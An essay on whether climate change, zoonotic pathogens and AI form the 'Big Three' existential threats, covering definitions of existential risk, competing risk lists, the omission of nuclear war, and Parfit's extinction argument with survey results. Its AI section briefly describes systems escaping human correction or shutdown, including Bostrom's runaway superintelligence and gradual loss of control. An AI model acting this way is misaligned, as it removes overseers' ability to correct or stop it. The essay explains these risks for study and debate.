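# Climate change, zoonotic pathogens and AI as the "Big Three" existential threats, and whether "existential" admits degrees

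## What "existential threat" means, and the three threats in brief

An existential threat, taken literally, is a danger to something's existence. In discussions of the long-term future, that something is humanity, and three dangers often appear together as the "Big Three": climate change, diseases that jump from animals to people, and artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that would otherwise take human intelligence. People disagree about whether one of the three can be "more existential" than another. They disagree partly about the dangers and partly about the word, which philosophers, legislators and politicians apply to different things. The *Oxford English Dictionary*, quoted in Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015), defines the adjective as "of or pertaining to existence", which leaves open whose existence is at stake and what counts as losing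 it.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and existential risk

Extinction is the death of every member of the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out two problems with treating it as the whole of the worst case. First, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so the concern is premature extinction. Second, some outcomes would leave people alive and still be about as bad. The wider term "existential catastrophe" therefore covers both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, from one source or from all of them together.

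The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its first standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002): a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached it by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

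"Terminal" here covers more than death. For a single person, Bostrom's examples include severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison. The test is whether the victims can recover, so he classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He added that he did not mean such events would be acceptable.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction", or with a severe and lasting loss of its chances of "desirable future development". He also extended the scale of scope to include time, so that the gravest risks are those that affect all, or almost all, future generations. He then divided the outcomes into four classes based on technological maturity, a state in which humanity's productivity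 and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity; survive but never reach it, because civilisation collapses for good or progress stops; reach it in a form that is bad beyond repair; or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. He divides the outcomes into extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form). He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as requiring that "the greater part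 of our potential is gone and very little remains". This can happen without a dramatic event. Ord compares a civilisation that locks itself into its present state to parents who choose not to educate their child, since in both cases nobody suffers at once but the loss may be permanent.

These definitions can seem odd because a disaster's death toll alone doesn't determine whether it is existential. A plague that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, while a peaceful but permanent stagnation might be one.

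Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. It covers the risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity recovers, so it includes every existential risk and many others. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction, which leaves out collapse and dystopia. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) follow the same usage in their assessment of such risks for the government at the research organisation RAND. But the Act also has a joint category of "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes any danger capable of wrecking critical infrastructure or doing significant harm to civilisation. The definitions remain in dispute, and *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises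 Bostrom's threshold as "unnecessarily high".

### Threat, risk and catastrophe

People use "existential risk" and "existential threat" for three different things: the source of a danger, the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and the catastrophe itself. Bostrom's example of a cave that may be home to a hungry lion helps to distinguish them. The lion is the threat, the chance that it kills someone who walks in is the risk, and the death is the catastrophe. A gate across the mouth of the cave reduces the risk, but it doesn't make the lion less hungry or the death less complete if the gate fails.

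Risk in this sense depends on what people know. Bostrom's own point about the cave was that even an empty one is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether there is a lion inside. His 2002 essay gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Some of those involved worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule it out at the time.

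Specialists mix up the terms too. Convergence Analysis cites a model of pandemics in which each outbreak has a small chance of "causing an existential risk". This could mean a chance of extinction or a chance of creating a risk of extinction. Other researchers inferred from the context that the modellers meant extinction itself, reasoning that any global pandemic surely carries at least some risk of extinction.

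Disaster planners use stricter definitions. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption, which is close to the meaning of "threat". Risk depends on the hazard together with exposure (who and what is in the way), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and capacity (how well they can cope), according to *Disaster risk* by the UN's disaster agency, UNDRR. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard but poses hardly any risk. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) extends this scheme to global and existential catastrophes. It treats climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards, so the three threats overlap.

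### How "existential" came to mean "very grave"

In politics the thing under threat is usually a state, a community or a way of life. The phrase became common in American debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when there were rumours that al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction. The Australian news site Crikey reports that Dick Cheney, Tony Blair and Condoleezza Rice all used the word, and that the columnist William Safire wrote about its overuse. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, later applied it to Islamic State. Others kept to the literal meaning. The Spectator's *Existential threat* (2015), a column on usage, quotes the historian Max Hastings as writing that Islamic fanatics could cause pain and grief but posed no existential threat of the kind that Hitler's Germany had.

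The political scientist Steve Saideman makes the same distinction between harming a country and ending it. In his view, Iran with a handful of nuclear weapons would be an existential threat to Israel but not to the United States or Canada. Israeli writers do use the phrase literally, to mean a threat to the survival of a single country. *The Iranian Existential Threat* (Oren and Klein Halevi, 2026) describes a duty to defend Israel "from annihilation".

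By 2019 "existential" was common enough that a large online dictionary made it the word of the year. Searches jumped in February, when Bernie Sanders called climate change an existential crisis, and again in June, when Joe Biden said that President Trump was "literally an existential threat to America". Biden was talking about the country's core values. "Existential crisis" is used even more loosely, partly because it has an older sense of a person's doubts about the meaning of life. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2024) collects headlines about the existential crises of baseball, law schools and Iowa, and notes that no one expects Iowa to cease to exist.

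One explanation for why politicians use the word "existential" is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. Securitisation is the process by which an ordinary public issue becomes a matter of security. A speaker presents the issue as an existential threat. If the audience agrees, it will support extraordinary measures; if not, the attempt has failed, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that such measures can escape legal and political control. On this theory, calling something an existential threat is partly a request for emergency powers or effort, and a speaker can have reason to make that request about a danger that nobody expects to wipe out humanity.

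### The three threats

**Climate change.** Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, trap heat and warm the planet. The most direct danger is heat. When the air is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating, and even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats and dies. Heat and drought also cut harvests, and if several of the main growing regions failed together, there might not be enough food to trade. Hunger and mass migration could then lead states, some of them with nuclear weapons, to fight over land and water. Greaves describes a case in which extreme warming permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction more likely. *Toby Ord The Precipice* (McNicoll, 2021), a review of Ord's book, mentions a more drastic scenario in which a runaway greenhouse effect (warming that feeds on itself) reduces humanity to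 a remnant clinging to life. Bostrom put "moderate global warming" among the endurable risks and runaway warming among the possible causes of extinction, so the label depends on how far the warming goes. Ord worries less that warming would end humanity this century than that people alive now could lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return.

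**Zoonotic pathogens.** A zoonotic pathogen is a disease-causing organism, such as a virus, that passes from animals to people. The *2020 Human Development Report*, from the UN's development agency (UNDP), linked the rise in such pathogens to the pressure that people put on the planet. To cause a pandemic, a zoonotic pathogen must first infect a person (spillover) and then spread between people, which many never do. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but hardly ever passes between people. A pathogen that is both deadly and easy to catch is the main fear. Bostrom asked what would happen if AIDS were as contagious as the common cold, and noted that travel, the food trade and city life all help a new disease spread. A pandemic would not have to kill everyone to count as existential. Greaves includes one after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation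 never returns. An engineered pathogen is one that people have altered or built. It may start out as a zoonotic organism, but its maker can try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long symptomless period, easy spread and a high death rate. People can also make a dangerous pathogen without intending harm. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Natural and engineered pathogens differ in origin, but governments may plan for both at once. Congress asked for an assessment of severe pandemics, whether natural or synthetic, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

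**Artificial intelligence.** *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) names malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control among the dangers of AI systems that can act and pursue goals on their own. A person or group with bad intentions might use AI to design a weapon, perhaps an engineered pathogen, or to watch and police a population so thoroughly that a dictatorship could never fall. People could lose control without intending any harm if they build systems more capable than themselves, give them goals that differ from what they really wanted, and then find that they can no longer correct or stop them. Bostrom illustrated this with a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, that is told to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question. Control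 could also be lost slowly. Convergence Analysis points to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which there may never be a definite moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

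## Why these three are grouped, and what the list leaves out

No known book or report coined the name "Big Three" for climate change, zoonotic pathogens and AI. The label is informal, and people also use it for other trios. In *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS about a study of health threats, "the familiar big three" are pandemics, climate and conflicts.

The closest thing to an official version of this grouping is in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), where Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that technological advances, climate change and the rise in zoonotic diseases had created a chance of catastrophic or even existential disaster on several connected fronts. He was writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which helps explain why he included zoonotic diseases. But he referred to technology in general rather than AI, and he began with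 nuclear weapons, which gave humanity the power to cause its own extinction. The political scientist Ian Bremmer came closer to the trio in *The Power of Crisis* (2022), which covers global health emergencies, climate change and the AI revolution.

### What the three have in common

The case for grouping the three is strongest if we treat them as one kind of political problem, whatever their relative chances of killing everyone, because all of them cross borders. Greenhouse gases mix through the atmosphere, so one country's emissions warm every other country. Air passengers can carry a new virus to another continent before anyone has noticed it, and a company can offer an AI system to users in most of the world at once. The Hindustan Times quotes Sebastian Farquhar, lead author of an Oxford report on existential risk, making the same point, although his examples were disease, climate change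 and nuclear winter.

People also cause these threats or make them worse. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have endangered our species for its whole history of about 200,000 years without ending it. From that record, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (Farquhar et al., 2017) infers that natural catastrophes are very unlikely to end humanity in the next hundred years. The dangers that people create are too new to support the same inference. Greenhouse gases and AI fit this description easily. Zoonotic pathogens fit it only in part, because animals carried viruses long before there were cities, but people have changed how often those viruses get a chance to infect us.

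Alexandra Bell heads the group that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports her view that there is still time to fix these problems because we created them ourselves. But people cannot always undo what they cause. Farquhar and his colleagues expected about 40 per cent of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide to remain in the air a thousand years later. A government that waits until the warming hurts therefore cannot cool the planet quickly by cutting emissions.

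That is a reason to act early, and similar reasons apply to the other two threats. Health workers can trace and isolate ten patients far more easily than ten million. If people irreversibly lose control of an AI system, by definition only the precautions they took beforehand can help.

Early action, though, is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. A country that cuts its emissions, watches for new viruses or holds back a dangerous AI system bears the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country has a reason to do too little and hope that others will do more. The Global Priorities Project expects governments to underinvest in reducing existential risk for this reason. Guterres applied similar reasoning to AI in September 2026, telling reporters that voluntary pauses in development would fail if only a few countries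 took part, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

Researchers working with the UN's disaster agency and the International Science Council looked for common features more systematically. They used a survey of specialists, with 254 usable responses, to help narrow a catalogue of 302 hazards to ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Such hazards tend to spread or grow by themselves, move from one system to another (from health to trade, for example), overwhelm the usual emergency services and wear down the trust that a joint response needs. The ten included deadly pandemics, but the researchers counted climate change and AI separately, as amplifiers.

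However, the ten also included nuclear weapons and armed conflict between states. The common features are good reasons to list climate change, pandemics and AI as global threats, but not reasons to limit the list to those three.

### How the threats feed one another

A second argument for the grouping is that each threat can make the others worse. The best-known example is the effect of environmental damage on disease. When farmers and companies clear forest for crops or cattle, some of the surviving animals move to the edges of fields and villages, where they feed close to livestock and people. A virus that used to circulate only among bats or rodents then has more chances to reach a person, either directly or through a farm animal.

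*Are we ignoring a black elephant in the Anthropocene?* recounts that disease ecologists had warned about zoonotic pandemics for years before COVID-19. "Black elephant" is the columnist Thomas Friedman's term for a disaster with enormous effects that everyone can see coming. COVID-19 is weaker evidence for the mechanism behind such pandemics than the name suggests because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knew exactly how the virus had jumped to people.

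Warming adds to the effect of lost habitat. As temperatures rise, many animals move uphill or towards the poles to stay in a climate they can tolerate. Species that had never met then share territory and can pass viruses to one another, and some end up nearer to people. Mosquitoes and ticks, which carry several diseases from animals to humans, can survive in places that used to be too cold. *Climate Change and Zoonotic Disease Outbreaks*, a review of the evidence, describes how climate change upsets the balance among species, which raises the chance of serious outbreaks in animals and people. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) also links worsening pandemic threats, especially zoonotic viruses, to warming and the destruction of nature.

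These steps give viruses more chances to infect people, but they don't make any virus deadlier, and many of those chances still produce no outbreak. The link therefore supports a claim about how often new outbreaks will start much more than it supports a claim about extinction.

AI affects the risk from pathogens mainly through engineered ones. Making one takes specialist knowledge, which limits how many people could try. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the necessary talent, training and access to technology. A general-purpose AI model can explain difficult science to someone with less training, and specialised tools can propose biological designs faster than an expert could. Both would increase the number of people able to make a pathogen, and with it the chance that one of them wants to do harm.

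The same paper describes an AI system that proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours of a simple change to its set-up. These were computer designs for chemicals, not organisms, so the example is evidence of how quickly AI can design candidate weapons, not of how hard they are to make or release. Newer tools are more relevant to biological threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) reports that some AI models can now design new proteins, both useful and harmful, and that others can design novel viruses that work. It adds that there are few safeguards against misuse and that surprise gives attackers a strong advantage. A contagious disease could spread around the world before a vaccine was ready.

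A pandemic could also make climate change worse. If warming became severe, governments might use solar radiation management, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. This would offset the warming effect of greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If a devastating pandemic or a war stopped the spraying when a thick layer of particles was in place, and nobody resumed it within a few months, the offset warming would arrive very quickly. The Global Priorities Project identifies this sudden stop as the only known direct effect of the technique that could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe.

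AI could also weaken the response to the other two threats by making false information easy to produce, which could keep the public from agreeing on basic facts about a virus or the climate.

The three threats are linked, but not in a single chain. Warming and habitat loss affect natural pathogens, while AI mostly affects engineered ones. The argument that all three threats worsen one another therefore depends on "pathogens" covering both kinds.

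### The rival lists

Such lists vary with who draws them up and why. Farquhar and his Oxford colleagues, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, wrote an overview for diplomats and policymakers that covered nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics, AI, global totalitarianism, natural disasters and dangers nobody has thought of yet. The Hindustan Times mentioned only nuclear war, extreme climate change and pandemics, so its readers would not have learned that the report also covered AI.

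Torres (2018), in *Facing disaster*, named three "Great Challenges" for scholars of existential risk. The first is environmental degradation, including climate change and species loss. The second is the spread of enormous destructive power through dual-use technologies, which can be used for good or harm. The third is AI that exceeds human intelligence in every field but has the wrong values. This list differs from the Big Three in its second member, which replaces zoonotic pathogens with a category broad enough to include engineered ones.

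Two lists from 2023 differ on which threats belong beside AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". It didn't mention climate change, though "such as" leaves room for it. The signatories wanted AI taken as seriously as dangers that governments already accepted. A few months later, Axios' *Existential threats to humanity are soaring this year* (2023) listed nuclear weapons, climate change and AI as the three threats that many experts consider existential, and left out disease.

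Official lists tend to be longer. For the US government, Willis and colleagues assessed the risks over the next 30 years from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Emergency planners have less reason than campaigners to care whether people caused the danger.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the statement *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) with the latest setting of its Doomsday Clock. Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs helped to found the Bulletin in 1945, and it created the clock in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 its Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. The board chooses the setting by judgement rather than by calculating a probability.

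The board named nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and AI as dangers that need international cooperation, and blamed Russia, China, the United States and other powers for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic instead of cooperating. It noted that carbon dioxide had reached 150 per cent of its preindustrial level and that none of the last three UN climate summits had emphasised phasing out fossil fuels. On disease, it called the weakening of American public health perhaps the most immediate concern. It also objected that the United States, Russia and China were building AI into their armed forces despite doubts about its accuracy.

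The Global Challenges Foundation publishes an annual report on catastrophic risks and changes which risks it covers. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* focused on climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* added near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. The 2021 edition included pandemics, but the 2026 edition has no separate entry for them.

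Guterres has changed his list too. At Davos in January 2024 he named climate change and AI (World Economic Forum, 2024). In another speech, reported by Gregory Walton, he said that conflicts, inequalities, the climate crisis and out-of-control technology might at worst threaten our existence. In September 2026 he was back to "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Six days later he repeated these to the General Assembly but put war and peace first among "four great tests of power", according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

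| List | Climate change | Disease | AI | Nuclear war | Also named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project, 2017 | Yes, if extreme | Engineered pandemics | Yes, though not in the newspaper's version | Yes | Totalitarianism, natural disasters, unknown dangers |
| Torres, 2018 | Yes | Not by name | Yes, if it surpasses humans and has the wrong values | Not by name | Loss of species, dual-use technologies |
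| United Nations, 2021 | Yes | Zoonotic diseases | "Technological advances" | Yes | None |
| Bremmer, 2022 | Yes | Global health emergencies | Yes | No | None |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | No | Pandemics | Yes | Yes | None |
| Axios, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, if rapid and severe | Severe pandemics | Yes | Yes | Asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes |
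| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2026 | Yes | Misuse of biotechnology, weakened public health | Yes | Yes | Autocracy, as something that makes the rest worse |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Yes | No separate entry | Yes, in military decisions | Yes, among weapons of mass destruction | Loss of species, asteroids |
| Guterres, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Inequality |

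Ten lists are too few to prove much, but nine of them include climate change and all ten include AI or technology in some form. Disease has the weakest claim to a place in the Big Three, since six lists name it and seven name nuclear war. Only the UN's 2021 text uses the word "zoonotic".

Inequality is the oddest entry, since it's hard to see how it could end humanity by itself. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, argues that it belongs because it multiplies the other two threats. The poor suffer most from a changing climate and have the least means to cope, and AI may concentrate wealth and power further, which could lead to instability and conflict. By contrast, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists holds that the rise of autocracies isn't itself an existential threat, but makes other threats harder to reverse by making cooperation harder. The board's approach seems clearer,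 because if everything that worsens an existential threat counted as one, the list would have no obvious end.

### The missing nuclear war

The most serious objection to the Big Three is that nuclear war shares every feature meant to justify the grouping. People invented the weapons, the effects would cross borders, no country can remove the danger alone, and action has to come before the war.

After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block enough sunlight to cool the whole planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which an exchange of 4,000 nuclear weapons lowers temperatures by about 8°C and stops people growing food for four or five years. Some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand, but they'd be vulnerable to any further disaster. Other models suggest that even a regional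 war with 100 weapons could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though that may be too pessimistic. Farquhar and his colleagues stress that these climate effects are very uncertain.

Nuclear war has also remained a danger since the Cold War. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health counts nuclear conflict as one of only two threats that could cause extinction this century, and it found records of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. In 2025, three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers threatened to escalate: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June. New START, the last major treaty limiting the strategic nuclear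 weapons of the United States and Russia, was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, warned that nothing would then prevent a runaway arms race.

Nuclear war is an old danger with its own treaties and diplomats, but that is a weak reason to leave it off the list, even if the list is meant to draw attention to newer dangers. The treaties are in worse shape than they once were, and the same reasoning would also exclude climate change, which has had its own treaties and summits for decades.

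A better reply is that nuclear war could result from the other threats. Warming could push nuclear-armed states into war, and a military AI system could give a false warning of an attack or launch weapons itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes the second possibility seriously enough to ask the three largest military powers for guidelines on AI in nuclear command. But a nuclear war could also begin with a border dispute or a faulty radar that had nothing to do with climate change or AI, so counting it only as a consequence of other threats would hide the risks that come from the weapons themselves.

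The most interesting reply is that the list is meant to show governments where they need to work together, not to rank extinction risks. On this view, a threat can deserve a place even if it's unlikely to kill everyone, and the exact order of the threats matters very little. Guterres's own lists make more sense when read this way. In 2021 he argued that the world needed better definitions of catastrophic and existential risks but could not wait for agreement on them before acting. He also wanted preparations to work for any type of crisis, since nobody knows which will come next. He proposed a UN "Emergency Platform" that would automatically bring together governments, banks, companies and other groups once a crisis was big enough, whether it began with a virus, a cyberattack or a war.

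I find this a good defence of having a short, informal list, but it doesn't explain the absence of nuclear war. If the list is for threats that require cooperation, it can leave out asteroids, because one powerful country might be able to deflect an asteroid for everybody. But it has to include nuclear war, because preventing that takes the agreement of most or all countries. The omission is easiest to defend if we read the Big Three as additions to a danger that everyone already knows about. Guterres's 2021 passage is structured this way, starting with the bomb and then adding technology, climate change and zoonotic disease.

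### Zoonotic or engineered?

The other objection is that the list names the wrong kind of pathogen, because if the concern is extinction, natural diseases seem an unlikely cause. The Global Priorities Project cites records of 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500, of which scientists attributed 31, less than 4 per cent, to infectious disease. None of the mammals and amphibians among those 31 species lived all over the world, and in each case other causes contributed. Humans, by contrast, are numerous, live almost everywhere and can change their behaviour when they notice a disease spreading.

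Evolution also makes a natural disease that infects and kills everyone unlikely. A pathogen that kills its victims very quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection tends to work against extreme deadliness, though there are exceptions. People who engineer pathogens aren't bound by this tendency, which is why the Oxford report has a heading for engineered pandemics and none for natural ones. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, likewise lists engineered biology with climate change, nuclear weapons and AI as the new threats that people have created.

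Listing only zoonotic pathogens leaves out "mirror" cells, which some scientists had suggested building, largely from curiosity. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and nearly all life on Earth uses the same form of each. Mirror cells would be made from the opposite forms, so they would be neither zoonotic nor altered versions of an existing disease. Nobody has made one yet, and in late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against doing so. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the scientists reasoned that predators and immune systems might fail to recognise or destroy such cells, which could then grow unchecked through most ecosystems and eventually kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. Readers of the list would not learn of this reason to avoid making them.

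Defenders of the word "zoonotic" have two reasonable answers. First, a natural pandemic could be existential without killing everyone, as in Greaves's example of survivors who never rebuild. The Global Priorities Project notes that no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population, so nobody knows how well modern societies would recover from one that did. Second, many preparations, such as laboratories that spot unfamiliar infections, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can produce a new vaccine quickly, are useful wherever the disease came from. The American cuts that worried the Bulletin would weaken the response to both avian influenza and a deliberate attack.

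These answers are reasons to include natural pandemics, but they don't justify leaving out engineered ones. Treating the list as a guide to cooperation makes the choice of the word "zoonotic" more important, because the two kinds of pandemic need different prevention. To prevent spillover, governments protect forests, inspect farms and monitor wildlife. To prevent the release of an engineered pathogen, they need rules for laboratories, checks on who can obtain dangerous material, limits on what AI tools will help with, and a stronger treaty against biological weapons. In 2025, the present treaty's fiftieth anniversary, its members took no meaningful steps to strengthen it. "Pandemics, whatever their origin" would be a clumsier name for the second member of the Big Three, but it would point governments towards both sets of measures.

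## The argument that extinction is all or nothing, so existential threats have no grades

When someone calls AI "more existential" than climate change, a natural reply is that the phrase makes no sense, because humanity either dies out or it doesn't. This is the binary view. Written out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction either happens or does not happen.
2. A threat is existential if it could cause extinction.
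3. So no existential threat is more existential than another.

The argument is about extinction in the strict sense. It works less well for existential catastrophes that leave survivors, since some might destroy more of humanity's potential than others.

Even for extinction, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. They concern an outcome and the threats that could lead to it, but they don't compare those threats. To reach the conclusion, we also have to assume that threats with the same worst outcome are equally existential.

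### Parfit's three outcomes

One of the best arguments for putting extinction in a class of its own is a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference was between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

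Parfit's answer depends on what happens after the war. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because a war that killed 99 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive today would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million. Globaïa, a group that maps existential risks, retells the story with survivors who live through a dark age lasting centuries and then rebuild civilisation. If nobody survives, civilisation is not rebuilt and no later generations exist.

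Those generations could be very large. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive now. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. But if humanity survives, other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters so much.

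Parfit's comparison helps the binary view because it makes the differences between ways of going extinct look small. People might suffer more in a famine than in a fast-moving plague, but if either killed everyone, the same future would be lost. With 10^16 lives at stake, how the last 8 billion people died would hardly affect the total.

This reasoning has two weak points. It assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would recover, which nobody can know, and that it is good for additional happy people to exist. Some philosophers reject the second assumption because a person who never exists isn't there to be harmed, so they consider the last 80 million deaths no worse than any other 80 million.

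### Whether other people agree with Parfit

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction about what most people would think. They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and didn't specify a nuclear war. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible.

Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then chose whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

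In the largest experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups. One group answered the plain question. Another answered it about zebras, because the researchers expected people to feel less strongly for the victims. A third considered a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and far better future, without war, crime or depression.

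The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain question and the version with the very good future to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
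|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. On the plain question, only 50 of 213 Britons and 27 of 144 Americans shared his view. Schubert and colleagues think the others focused on the victims and neglected the long term. The zebra and reminder results fit this explanation in both countries. The sterility result is less secure because the difference from the plain question was not quite statistically significant among Americans.

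The researchers also suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder practically told people what to consider, and 61 per cent of the Americans who read it still disagreed with Parfit. Some of them may have understood his point and cared more about the deaths. The version with the very good future is weaker evidence about reflection, because it changed the case by guaranteeing both a recovery and a near-perfect world.

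The answers from people focused on existential risk are also hard to interpret. The group was small, and its members may have taken up the cause because they already agreed with Parfit, or may have come to agree with him by working on it.

Later surveys have repeated the simpler question of whether human extinction would be bad at all. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues reported that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought so. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reported somewhat lower figures of 69 per cent of 185 Americans, 70 per cent of 143 people in China and 66 per cent of another 251 Americans. Most of the others thought extinction would be neither good nor bad. These surveys didn't repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent, and Caviola worked on both papers, so they are not an independent check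 on the main result.

### The grammar of "extinct"

The binary view also has some support from ordinary English, because "more extinct" sounds wrong. Linguists call an adjective gradable if things can have more or less of the property it describes, as with "tall" and "expensive". Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* classes "extinct" as nongradable, using the odd-sounding claim that dinosaurs are more extinct than spotted owls as an example.

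Kennedy and McNally argue that "dead", which seems to be the same kind of word, is gradable, since people say "half dead" and "almost dead". The word is true only at the top of its scale. A half-dead plant is not dead, and it would be strange to call a plant dead while admitting that part of it still seemed alive.

People say "almost extinct", so perhaps "extinct" is the top of a scale. That would barely weaken the view that extinction is all or nothing, because a species with one living member would be near the top but still not extinct, and no species could be more than extinct.

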